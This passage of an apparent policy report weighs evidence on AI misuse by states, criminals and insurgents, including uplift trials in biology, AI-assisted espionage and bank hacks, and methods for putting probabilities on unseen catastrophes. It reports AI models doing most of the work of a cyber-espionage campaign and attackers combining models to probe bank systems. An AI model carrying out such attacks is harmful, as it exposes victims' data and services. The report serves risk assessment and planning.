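The opposite mistake is to treat a model's failure at a dangerous task as proof that it is safe. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Suppose testers ask a model for help with a dangerous task 60 times and it fails every time. Its true success rate could be nearly 5 percent, and a determined user might ask a thousand times. The testers may also have used poor prompts.

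### Do models help people?

Researchers measure uplift by comparing people who have a model with similar people who don't. In an early study, published in 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND had small teams plan a biological attack on paper, some with a language model and some with only the internet. Experts scored the plans and found no significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were. The study tested only planning, and the models it used are now long out of date.

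Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

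For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They attended 39 four-hour sessions and could try each task as often as they liked, but nobody taught them the techniques. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used a model. The researchers had registered their main outcome in advance, so they could not switch to a more striking one afterwards.

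That main outcome was completing the three central tasks. In the group with models, 4 of 77 people succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the internet group. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a large reduction in the success rate to more than a doubling. If two more people with models had succeeded, that group would have had the higher success rate.

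Other results favoured the models somewhat. 68.8 percent of people with models succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 percent of people without, and those with models finished about six days earlier. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4. The interval around that estimate ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect.

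The uplift of 1.4 for a typical task can't be applied to every stage of a scenario, because it is an average over tasks that differed a great deal. Multiplying it across three tasks would give an uplift of about 2.7, but the same statistical model estimated an uplift of only 1.32 for completing all three central tasks, again with an interval that includes no effect.

Both groups of participants rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single language model. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to models came to find them less helpful, while those without access became more convinced that a model would have helped. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got genetic sequences wrong, which a beginner would struggle to notice.

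### What a trial can miss

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without a model and 40 percent with one, but the tasks turned out much harder than they expected. If access to a model had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have missed the effect almost two times out of three. By a rough calculation, reliably detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent would take about 300 people in each group, four times as many as took part.

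The result is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but only weak evidence against a modest uplift, which could still matter if many people tried.

The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. The researchers supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project or hide from the police. These omissions made the trial easier than an attack, but its time limits made it harder. Participants had only eight weeks, could work for only four hours a day, and could not study at home. A group with six months and one trained biologist might get more from a model, because the biologist could recognise a wrong answer. Zhang's argument about naming the attacker applies here, since a trial with beginners is weak evidence about someone like Bruce Ivins.

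The choice of comparison matters just as much. Suppose 5 percent of people succeed with the internet alone, 7 percent with an open-weight model anyone can already download, and 8 percent with a new model. The new model's uplift is 1.6 compared with the internet alone, but only about 1.14 compared with the open-weight model. The first figure measures how much AI has changed the danger, while the second is more useful to a developer deciding whether to release the new model. Both are correct, but a report that gives only one can make the same model look alarming or harmless, depending on which it gives.

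An internet-only group is also becoming artificial, and in a few years it may be hard to find people who would naturally work without a model. Hong's team had to block AI summaries in search engines, and four people in its internet-only group still admitted to occasionally using AI tools.

No comparable trial with models from 2026 appears to have been published. Such a trial is needed to connect AISI's results to the separatists, because AISI measured what models did alone, not how much they would help a human attacker. AISI's result also suggests that uplift may be the wrong measure for some cyberattacks, since a person who only has to give the model a target needs very little skill.

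### Attempts by states and criminals

In November 2025, Anthropic reported what it called the first cyber-espionage campaign largely carried out by AI, and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. By its account, people chose about thirty targets, built the system that directed the model, and approved each move to a new phase. The model did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the work, including searching for weaknesses and sorting stolen data. The attackers got into only a few of the targets, and the model's output sometimes included false findings.

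This is the best documented case of a hostile state using a frontier model to attack. It supports the claim that such actors attempt these attacks and give the model much of the work. But the aim was spying, which many states already do competently without AI. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers suspected of using AI agents for cyberattacks on South Korean banks* adds that a security company later described fully autonomous attacks on Taiwan by hackers linked to China.

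The South Korean attacks came to light on 30 September 2026. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that within a week, seven financial firms had disclosed leaks affecting at least 68,000 people. The data included names, incomes and loan limits. The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026) reports that the attackers avoided the banks' core networks and probed systems used by employees, contractors and loan agents. Three of the banks together spent about $92 million on security the previous year. Officials saw no sign that the stolen data could be used directly for payments.

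Investigators found traces of ARTEX, a Chinese-language tool that uses AI to search for weaknesses, on a server they linked to the cyberattacks on Korean banks. The security company CrowdStrike said the attacker had combined it with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. The first two models are open-weight, so even a vigilant developer could have monitored only part of the work. Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, reports that CrowdStrike suspected a Chinese-speaking attacker who wanted money, while police were still considering whether one person or an organised group was responsible.

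South Korea's president said AI now lets people without special skills hack easily. The bank hacks may turn out to support him, but nobody can tell how much skill the attacker needed until the attacker is identified, since an expert could have used the same tools to save time. Mint's *South Korea bank hacks* reports that police had also not established that AI carried out the attacks.

By December 2026, hackers had also used AI against the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. The British attack disabled some of the Department for Work and Pensions' online services for days. It was closer to the blackout than the theft of loan records was, because people lost a service they depended on. None of the published accounts describes harm near the American laws' threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. Without an identified attacker, the cases can't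 be attributed to a state, a group or a criminal.

### The Indian cases

Casper told the Harvard Gazette that people involved in the Red Fort attack in India had consulted AI models about making harmful substances such as ricin. As printed, the remark combines two separate cases.

The Red Fort attack, a car bombing in Delhi on 10 November 2025, killed 11 people, according to the charge sheet India's National Investigation Agency filed in May 2026. Daily Excelsior's *Delhi Red Fort Blast* says the charge sheet accuses one man of asking ChatGPT and searching YouTube for help with making a rocket. He and others then allegedly built rockets and tested them in a forest. He is also accused of supplying parts for the car bomb, but the reported AI searches were about the rockets.

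The ricin case began three days earlier, when police in Gujarat arrested a doctor with alleged links to the Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan. He had started making the poison at home and in his restaurant but had not finished. ThePrint's *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan* reports that investigators found no connection with the Red Fort attack. News On AIR's *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot* (2026) reports that the NIA later accused him and two other men of planning mass poisonings in public places.

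Indago's *Disrupted ISKP Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025), an assessment based on press reports, says the doctor followed detailed instructions from a foreign handler and used search engines and ChatGPT to research materials and suppliers. If that is right, the handler provided the method and ChatGPT did roughly what a search engine does. The doctor also had his own medical training. GNET notes that more than 40 ricin plots and incidents since the late 1970s caused no mass casualties, generally because those involved produced only crude, impure toxin. The plot shows that extremists interested in poisons now turn to chatbots, but gives no reason to think ChatGPT brought this one closer to success.

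Both accounts also come from the prosecution's side. A charge sheet is a set of allegations, and investigators have an incentive to mention AI because it makes a case sound novel. The court may eventually see the conversations, which would be far more useful to scenario writers than the fact that someone asked, because they would show what the model answered or whether it refused.

### Links without direct evidence

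The table compares the evidence for two scenarios from previous sections. "None known" means there seems to be no well-documented public case or study.

| Link | An insurgent group causes mass harm | A faction holds a country with frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| The actor can get a model | Former Boko Haram members say the group used leading models | Armed forces and ministries already buy frontier models |
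| The model can do the work | Cyber ranges and breaches of real systems; mostly written tests in biology | Tests of single skills, but none known of AI running a state against resistance |
| The model helps this actor | Fighters' own accounts; a trial with beginners who were not terrorists | None known |
| The actor tries | Small plots and conventional attacks | Surveillance and censorship with AI, but no known attempt to replace officials and soldiers who might refuse |
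| Catastrophe follows | None known | None known |

The gaps in the right-hand column are wider. Forethought's argument applies only if AI can replace most of the people a ruler depends on, and no current system can. For example, a regime that uses AI to recognise faces at a protest still needs police officers willing to make the arrests. The evidence is therefore indirect and consists of histories of coups, experiments in which researchers hid goals in models, and forecasts of AI capability.

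Forethought expects cheap AI labour to let a leader use legal powers that the state lacks the staff to use fully. Researchers could test part of this now by asking two teams of lawyers to prepare the same ordinary tax audits, one with a model and one without, and comparing the hours. If the model cut the work by nine-tenths, a ministry that can now investigate 100 people a year could investigate 1,000 with the same staff. The trial wouldn't show that anyone intends to persecute opponents, but it would measure the staff time saved, at little cost and without any dangerous information.

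The evidence on insurgents does not show how a small gain would lead to mass death. Boko Haram's fighters report better weapons maintenance, and Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientists but still fell far short of its leader's aims. Neither case shows what a group like Aum would do with a model that could correct the group's mistakes.

A few months without a catastrophe are fair evidence against a prediction of immediate collapse but weak evidence about rarer events, because such a period would be likely even if the chance of a catastrophe were 10 percent a year. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* mentions sceptics of the warnings who point out that OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on many cyber tests, without a cyber catastrophe. GPT-5.5's safeguards may also have helped prevent one.

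### Who sees the evidence

AI companies hold much of the best evidence about misuse. They can see misuse of their closed models but not of downloaded ones, so published cases will tend to involve closed models even if attackers prefer open ones. South Korean investigators learned about the open models because the attacker left traces. If the attacker had been more careful, investigators might have found evidence of the data theft but no sign of AI.

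Police records are skewed toward plotters who got caught, who may be less skilled than those who didn't. Intelligence agencies may know of better examples but keep them secret to protect their sources. Banks and ministries are reluctant to disclose how someone broke in. A captured government could hide its use of AI from everyone except the people who carry it out, and it could punish them for talking.

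When a developer reports on its own model, outsiders can rarely check the account. Anthropic's disclosure of the espionage campaign embarrassed the company, which makes outright invention unlikely, but it also advertised a model that could do most of a spy agency's work. The estimate of 80 to 90 percent is hard to assess without the underlying records. Developers may also be slow to tell the people affected. According to Tom's Hardware, the Australian government complained that OpenAI took 84 days to inform it of a hacking incident involving the national health portal.

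AISI's results are more independent, because a public body chose the tests and published unfavourable caveats. But AISI still needs developers to supply unreleased models, or versions without safeguards. The December results cover only OpenAI's models, and AISI plans to test other companies' models on the same range. Hong's trial was also only partly independent. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, which had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

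### How quickly results age

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete with 80 percent reliability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Task length would grow nearly threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second, so a planner who relied on the older figure would have underestimated it by a factor of two. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks every time, so those tasks can no longer measure further progress.

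Hong and colleagues published their trial six months after it ended, which is fast for medical research, but by then developers had replaced most of the models used in it. The NCSC now advises organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. The rate of progress in cyber tasks can't be applied to laboratory work, which depends on manual skill and equipment, but it would be careless to assume that newer models help no more than those of 2025.

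If a model can take over Zero Energy, its successors probably can too, so the finding stays useful until defences improve. But a finding that models cannot do something may be wrong after the next release. AISI reported in April that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, and by May a newer version of the same model had done it. Scenario writers who rely on a negative finding should therefore name the model and the date of the test, and check the finding again whenever a stronger model comes out.

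## Can likelihoods be put on events that have never happened?

Some planners refuse to give a probability for an event like the invented blackout, because there are no past cases to count and experts' guesses can differ a thousandfold. The British government gives no likelihoods for its five scenarios, and Mengesha and colleagues rank capabilities by decision rules that don't need them. Critics of this approach reply that anyone who sets a budget has already assumed a likelihood, even if they don't write it down.

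Suppose hospital fuel reserves and heated shelters would cost $20 million a year and prevent $10 billion of harm if the blackout came. On average, the money is well spent only if the yearly chance of the blackout is above 1 in 500 ($20 million divided by $10 billion). In deciding whether to pay, a ministry implicitly judges whether the chance is at least that high.

The critics are right about this, but a budget implies only a limit on the likelihood, not an estimate of it. Two experts who put the chance of the blackout at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million disagree enormously, yet both should reject the reserves if the blackout is the only reason to buy them. If the reserves would pay for themselves in ordinary winter storms, the ministry can buy them without needing either estimate.

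Mengesha and colleagues call the usual approach "predict-then-act". They prefer "monitor-and-adapt", in which planners choose measures that work in many futures and revise them when agreed warning signs appear. Dutch flood planners use this approach. Mengesha and colleagues argue that it suits AI because new capabilities can appear abruptly and even the most probable scenario is unlikely to happen as predicted. They accept that a government with predictions could use them to weight the scenarios.

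Likelihoods are harder to avoid when money is short. A ministry that can afford either better security for the grid or closer inspection of laboratories, but not both, may find no measure that helps in every future. It then has to compare the two dangers, and if it leaves out their probabilities, it in effect treats them as equally likely.

### Writers and underwriters

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for producing the missing numbers. It contrasts frontier AI with medicine. A new drug may damage the liver, but doctors already know what liver damage looks like and how it affects patients, so a regulator mainly needs to find out how often the drug causes it. It took more than a century to develop the shared vocabulary, tests and reporting systems that make such harms countable. Nobody can yet list the harms that frontier AI might cause, and analysts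 can't give a probability to an event they haven't thought of.

The paper divides catastrophes into three classes:

- **Observed** events have already happened.
- **Imagined** events have not happened, but someone has described them in enough detail for others to estimate their cost.
- **Unimagined** events are possible, but nobody has thought of them. The paper labels them *solus Deus scit*, "God alone knows".

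An unimagined event can later be imagined or observed, and an imagined event can later be observed, but these changes never reverse. Given unlimited time, people would observe every possible catastrophe, but they would have to live through each one. Writing scenarios lets people imagine some events before they happen.

Carpenter and colleagues assign the work to two separate groups. An agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit or part of a government, writes a detailed account of one catastrophe. A community of underwriters, who price insurance, then estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. The underwriters also update their figures for events that have happened. The agency adds the risk from imagined events to the risk from actual ones, publishes the story with the numbers, and starts on another. The total leaves out any catastrophe not yet imagined,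 and Carpenter and colleagues warn that people who have written many scenarios may become overconfident that little remains to be imagined.

A useful story includes at least one turning point, where a different action would have prevented the loss. In the blackout, an employee of the grid operator might notice a strange login and ignore it. The underwriters can estimate the expected loss with and without that mistake. The difference is the most the operator should pay, on average, to prevent the mistake.

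An existing exercise under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act inspired the proposal. The Act requires American insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. The 2024 request described a car bomb that spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, and gave the street corner, the wind direction and the districts affected. Insurers had to estimate the cost of damaged property, interrupted business and medical care for workers. They could base their estimates on real contracts because they could look up which buildings and employers they covered in the area.

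As Carpenter and colleagues quote it, the request is for insurers to estimate their losses if the bomb goes off, not the chance that it will. Carpenter and colleagues' own procedure needs both, and no insurer has contracts from which it could work out how often terrorists will attack. The American exercise is therefore a good precedent only for estimating losses, which is the easier half of the proposal.

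### Why the two groups should be independent

A writer who has spent weeks making a catastrophe believable may end up believing it. An underwriter who had no part in the writing can accept that the scenario is possible and still estimate its frequency as close to zero. Carpenter and colleagues consider this the main benefit of separating writers from underwriters, because it can temper alarm about dramatic but very unlikely events.

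The separation works only if the underwriters are calmer than the writers. According to the paper, underwriters who are just as anxious could inflate the estimated risk past the point at which a regulator would ban or delay a technology, a mistake that an analyst who had never read the story would have avoided. Underwriters may also have a commercial interest in high estimates, since an insurer that sells cover against AI attacks benefits when customers think such attacks are likely.

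Independence between rounds also matters, because a team that writes ten stories about attacks on power grids may keep using the same plot, even though it will become quicker and cheaper. New writers cost more but are more likely to think of a different plot.

### Frequency multiplied by loss

The underwriters' two numbers go into a compound Poisson process, a standard model in insurance. Events happen at random, at an average rate of λ per year, and one event makes the next neither more nor less likely. Each event causes a loss Z, which varies around a mean of ξ. If N events happen in t years, the total loss is:

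X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

The expected total is λ × ξ × t, and the chance of at least one event is 1 − e^(−λt). The table applies both formulas to two invented events.

| | Regional blackout | National collapse of power and payments |
|---|---|---|
| Rate per year | 0.02 (once in 50 years) | 0.001 (once in 1,000 years) |
| Mean loss | $5 billion | $500 billion |
| Expected loss per year | $100 million | $500 million |
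| Chance of at least one in ten years | 18% | 1% |

The collapse accounts for $500 million of the combined expected loss of $600 million a year, although it has only a 1 percent chance of happening in the next decade. An official who considered only which event was more likely before 2036 would prepare for the blackout and neglect the collapse, which has the larger expected loss.

However, this ranking depends on the rate of collapse, which nobody can measure. If the collapse happens once in 10,000 years instead of once in 1,000, its expected loss falls to $50 million a year, less than the blackout's. If it happens once in 100 years, its expected loss rises to $5 billion a year. The combined annual figure therefore ranges from $150 million to $5.1 billion, depending on the guessed rate of collapse. Doubling the rate of the blackout would add only $100 million.

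Waiting does little to narrow the range. The chance of seeing no collapse in fifty years is 99.5 percent at the lowest of the three rates, 95 percent at the middle one and 61 percent at the highest. An analyst would need about 300 years without a collapse to reject even the highest rate at the usual 5 percent level, and AI will not stay the same for that long.

The average also doesn't show how uneven the losses are. If every collapse costs exactly $500 billion, the standard deviation of the yearly loss is √0.001 × $500 billion, or about $16 billion, more than thirty times the expected loss. A government that sets aside $500 million a year has covered the average, but would be almost $500 billion short if the collapse came next year. Carpenter and colleagues assume a decision-maker who cares only about averages, but many governments would pay extra to avoid a loss from which the country might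 not recover.

The assumption that events are independent is also doubtful. The paper acknowledges that a newly discovered weakness or a more capable model could set off a series of attacks, and that damage to the power grid would spread to transport and finance. Adding the expected losses of separate events still gives the right average total, as long as analysts don't count the same damage twice, but assuming independence understates the chance that several events happen together.

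### What the past alone leaves out

An analyst who relies only on past events divides their number by the number of years to get an annual rate, then multiplies that rate by their average cost. If the country has had one regional blackout in 50 years, and it cost $5 billion, the rate is 0.02 and the expected loss is $100 million a year. She has seen no national collapse, so she puts its rate and expected loss at zero.

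Even her figure for the blackout is uncertain. The standard error of a rate estimated this way is √(λ/T), where λ is the estimated rate and T is the number of years observed. Here that is √(0.02/50) = 0.02, as large as the estimate itself.

Carpenter and colleagues compare this analyst with one who adds the underwriters' figures for imagined events. They allow for the first analyst picking up part of the imagined risk casually, perhaps from a film or a conversation, and call that part π. If π is 0.2, her estimate falls short of the other by:

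(1 − π) × λ × ξ = 0.8 × 0.001 × $500 billion = $400 million a year

She also underestimates the variance of losses by the same fraction. The gap is largest at the beginning and shrinks as casual observers hear about dangers that others have described. The paper derives a stopping rule from this: a government should pay for another round as long as the better estimate and any resulting protective measures are worth more than the round costs.

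A serious weakness of the comparison is that it measures the first analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate rather than the true risk, which nobody knows. The paper allows for underwriters misjudging the size of losses but assumes that their errors average zero. Suppose the collapse happens once in 100,000 years, for a true expected loss of $5 million a year. The analyst's estimate of zero is then off by $5 million, and the underwriters' estimate of $500 million is off by $495 million.

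Carpenter and colleagues claim that even biased speculation is better than none if it produces new scenarios. This is reasonable for listing dangers, because a government can't prepare for something nobody has mentioned. But it doesn't generally hold for estimating their frequency, since an estimate more than twice the true value is further from the truth than an estimate of zero. Whether their procedure gives better estimates than the historical record therefore depends on whether people overestimate the frequency of catastrophes they have just read about. Carpenter and colleagues say the best way to find out whether the procedure is useful is to try it, but their paper doesn't include a trial.

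### Estimates of cyber risk

Several teams have quantified the risk of AI misuse since late 2025. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to sabotage of infrastructure and spying by the most capable states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each stage, as in the blackout table.

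The team connected these quantities in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probabilities for each quantity depend on the quantities that feed into it. The network starts with an AI model's results on two tests of hacking skill. An analyst can enter a better result and see how the expected damage changes.

Most of the other numbers came from judgement. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The team asked each of them for up to fifty estimates about a single scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the specialist's confidence that the true value lay between them. The specialists then discussed their reasons in a workshop and revised their answers. Because this process takes weeks or months, the team had a language model play five different experts for the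 other scenarios. The team used Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values from each expert's ranges and combines them, to produce a spread of possible losses.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage. The team had kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to help attackers, so this count means less than it seems to. Expected damage fell in the other two, large-company ransomware and state espionage. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers. Their ranges were also narrower than those in the baseline without AI, which removed some of the most expensive outcomes.

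The human and simulated experts gave similar probabilities, differing by less than 6 percent on average. They disagreed much more about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, for which the simulated estimates were up to 70 percent lower. These differences multiply, so the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated one.

The humans' average was also higher than most of the values in their distribution, because a few very large estimates pulled it up. If three experts think that AI multiplies the damage by 1.2, 1.5 and 30, the average is 10.9, even though two of them think AI makes little difference. Reporting only the average would hide this. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that critics can say which one they dispute, which is harder when a risk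 is described only as "moderate".

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use a similar formula in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* to ask when AI companies should tighten their safeguards. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They then add their own assumptions about how many more attacks a model as capable as Mythos Preview would make possible and how many more would succeed. On these assumptions, a developer would have to cut effective access to about 1.5 percent of the public level to keep the extra harm below $1 billion a year. That implies about $67 billion a year in extra harm if anyone could use the model.

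With the lowest baseline of $100 billion, the estimated extra harm from public access would still be about $13 billion a year, so the conclusion that it would exceed $1 billion holds even if the baseline is far off. Anterola and colleagues describe their assumptions about AI as illustrative, but with the central baseline, those assumptions would have to overstate the extra harm more than sixtyfold before the conclusion failed. They also point out that their estimate is a yearly total for many separate crimes, while California's $1 billion threshold applies to a single incident. Extra fraud and ransomware could therefore cost $67 billion in a year without any one incident meeting the legal threshold for a catastrophe.

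Perhaps for these reasons, their proposed threshold doesn't use the dollar figures. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards when a model's rate of completing all 32 steps of The Last Ones, the simulated company network, is statistically distinguishable from zero. Under their test, one success in any number of attempts is enough. This makes the rule easy to check but more sensitive to a single lucky run than they seem to intend.

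### Biology and wider surveys

Anterola and colleagues applied the same formula to biological weapons and decided the evidence was too thin to support a number. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025), by contrast, divides a biological attack by a non-state actor into research, procurement, building and deployment, and proposes a score meant to be analogous to the expected casualties per incident. Such a score makes models easy to compare, but it can be no more reliable than the evidence for each stage. For example, the results of the laboratory trial with beginners were consistent with AI having reduced their success or more than doubled it.

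*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, held in three rounds in late 2025. After each round, participants could read one another's reasons and change their answers. The survey defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or a political harm such as the global collapse of democracy. The table gives the average probability of a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 for the two risks closest to misuse by states and groups.

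| Risk | If governments and companies continue as they are | With cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI used for weapons and cyberattacks | 21% (15 to 28%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% (12 to 25%) | 11% |

The ranges in brackets describe how precisely the survey measured the average opinion of experts like these, so a larger panel would make them narrower. They don't mean that the true probability is likely to lie between 15 and 28 percent, because all the experts could be wrong in the same direction.

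Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower figures, between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030, partly because they define the event differently. One tournament counted only events that kill about 800 million people, while the survey's financial threshold is one-fifth of the estimated yearly cost of ordinary cybercrime. If an expert counted the losses from many attacks together, two years of the extra cybercrime that Anterola and colleagues assume would pass the survey's threshold. So 21 percent may be a reasonable estimate of the likelihood of expensive crime and still be far too high for a single attack that kills a million people.

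Saeri and colleagues say their results are within a factor of ten of those from forecasting platforms. That is still a wide gap for a planner, because in the earlier example a factor of ten determined whether the collapse or the blackout had the larger expected loss.

### Why a detailed story seems likely

A good story can make an event seem more probable. In a 1983 paper, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested whether people follow a basic rule of probability, that two things can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all. They described Linda, an outspoken woman who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student, and asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. This mistake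 is called the conjunction fallacy.

They found a similar effect among 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of extreme answers) was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together. The more detailed event seemed more than three times as likely because the invasion gave the analysts a reason for the break.

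Some psychologists, notably Gerd Gigerenzer, object that people may not understand "probable" in its mathematical sense. A student might take the question about Linda to mean which description fits her better. The objection is fair for the Linda experiment, but it explains less about the analysts, who gave percentages. Wording still matters. When Tversky and Kahneman asked about men's ages and heart attacks, 65 percent of respondents broke the rule if the question used percentages, but only 25 percent did if it asked how many men out of 100 fitted each description.

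This is a problem for *Dark Speculation*, because Carpenter and colleagues want stories rich in causes and context. Such detail helps an underwriter estimate the loss. The Atlanta insurers needed the street corner and the wind direction to know which of their buildings were affected. But the same detail may lead the underwriter to raise her estimate of the story's probability when she should lower it.

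One solution is for underwriters to estimate frequency and average loss separately. They could first estimate how often a broad class of event occurs, such as any attack using AI that cuts power to more than a million people for a week. They could express this frequency as a count, such as how many of 1,000 countries like this one would suffer such an attack in a year. They could then use several detailed scenarios from that class to estimate the average loss.

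### Tetlock's scenario exercises

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested whether working through scenarios improves experts' judgement. He describes the tests in *Expert Political Judgment*, his 2005 book on a study of 284 experts who made more than 80,000 forecasts over almost twenty years. Some of the experts took part in scenario exercises about the futures of Canada and Japan. They gave probabilities for a complete set of possible outcomes, such as Quebec leaving Canada or staying. They then imagined how various outcomes could come about and judged the probabilities again.

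Imagining an outcome made it seem more likely to the experts, but they didn't lower their other estimates by the same amount, so their probabilities could add up to well over 100 percent even though only one outcome could happen. For example, an expert might give 60 percent to a united Canada, 50 percent to a negotiated separation and 40 percent to a hostile one, for a total of 150 percent.

The effect was strongest among the experts Tetlock called "foxes", who draw on many ideas and usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory. The foxes found something plausible in every story, while many hedgehogs dismissed whatever contradicted their theory. Open-minded people would otherwise be the best choice as underwriters, but they may also be the easiest to persuade.

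Quebec voted to stay in Canada in 1995 by little more than one percentage point, so an expert who had given separation a high probability was not foolish. One outcome can't settle what the right probability was. The totals above 100 percent are better evidence of a mistake, because they are wrong whatever the outcome.

Similar inflation may have affected the survey by Saeri and colleagues, who asked experts about 24 risks one at a time. On average, the experts gave 18 of them at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If the 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁸). Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks are related and the experts never estimated the total. The risks also overlap, so adding them up doesn't expose an error as it did in Tetlock's exercises. It would still be useful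 to ask a similar panel for one overall probability first, then ask how much of it belongs to each risk.

A scenario may improve the estimate of someone who has never thought of an attack on the grid and so gives it a probability of zero. The danger that a scenario will make an estimate worse is greatest for people who already know about a risk and then read a vivid account of it, as most participants in an AI exercise do.

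### Pairing scenarios with forecasts

In a 2020 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Tetlock and J. Peter Scoblic proposed a way to combine the two methods. Planners first write several very different scenarios. For each, they look for events that would happen early if the world were moving towards that future, and turn these into questions with a deadline and a clear answer. Forecasters give each question a probability and update it as news comes in. Because the questions resolve within months or a few years, planners can find out which forecasters are reliable long before any catastrophe.

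For the blackout, one question might be whether an open-weight model will complete AISI's Cooling Tower range before July 2027. Another might be whether a government will publicly blame a non-state group for an AI-assisted intrusion into a power company before the end of 2027. Planners need questions about both what models can do and what groups try to do.

A small calculation, with invented numbers, shows how an answer should change a planner's mind. Suppose she gives a 2 percent chance to a major blackout caused by AI before 2031. She thinks the answer to the Cooling Tower question would be yes in 90 percent of the futures that contain such a blackout, and in 30 percent of those that don't. If the answer is yes, her estimate should become:

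(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.3) ≈ 0.058

Her estimate rises from 2 percent to about 6 percent if the answer is yes, and falls to about 0.3 percent if it is no. But the 2, 90 and 30 percent figures behind this calculation are all her own judgement. Even if forecasters estimate the answer to the question accurately, that doesn't tell her how strongly it is connected with a blackout.

The evidence for the forecasting half of the proposal is good. Between 2011 and 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence community ran a tournament in forecasting world events, and the team that Tetlock led with Barbara Mellers beat its university rivals. Its best forecasters kept their lead from year to year, which they could hardly have done by luck. Most of the questions were about events in the following months, so the results don't show that the same people can estimate the chance of a catastrophe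 in 2035.

Much less is known about combining scenarios with forecasts. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology launched a public forecasting site, Foretell, in 2020 to link short-term questions to long-term scenarios about technology. No published trial seems to have tested whether officials who receive both scenarios and forecasts make better decisions than officials who receive only one. A government could run such a trial cheaply by giving similar teams different material and comparing their budgets and later forecasts.

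Planners who refuse to give probabilities can still use the questions as the warning signs that Mengesha and colleagues recommend. They would decide in advance what to do if an open-weight model completes Cooling Tower. An agency that wants to try *Dark Speculation* could use the questions to choose its underwriters. It could first ask candidates to forecast how many ransomware attacks will close a hospital next year, then have only those who forecast accurately assess the catastrophe scenarios.

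## How does this differ from the study of weapons proliferation?

Scholars of nuclear proliferation study which states acquire nuclear weapons, when and why. They have a short list of states, a record going back to 1945, and material that inspectors can weigh. Planners for AI misuse have almost none of this, yet many of the controls they discuss, such as tracking chips and guarding model weights, are modeled on nuclear ones. Those controls will probably work only where AI misuse resembles nuclear proliferation.

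### Why states want the bomb, and who could build one

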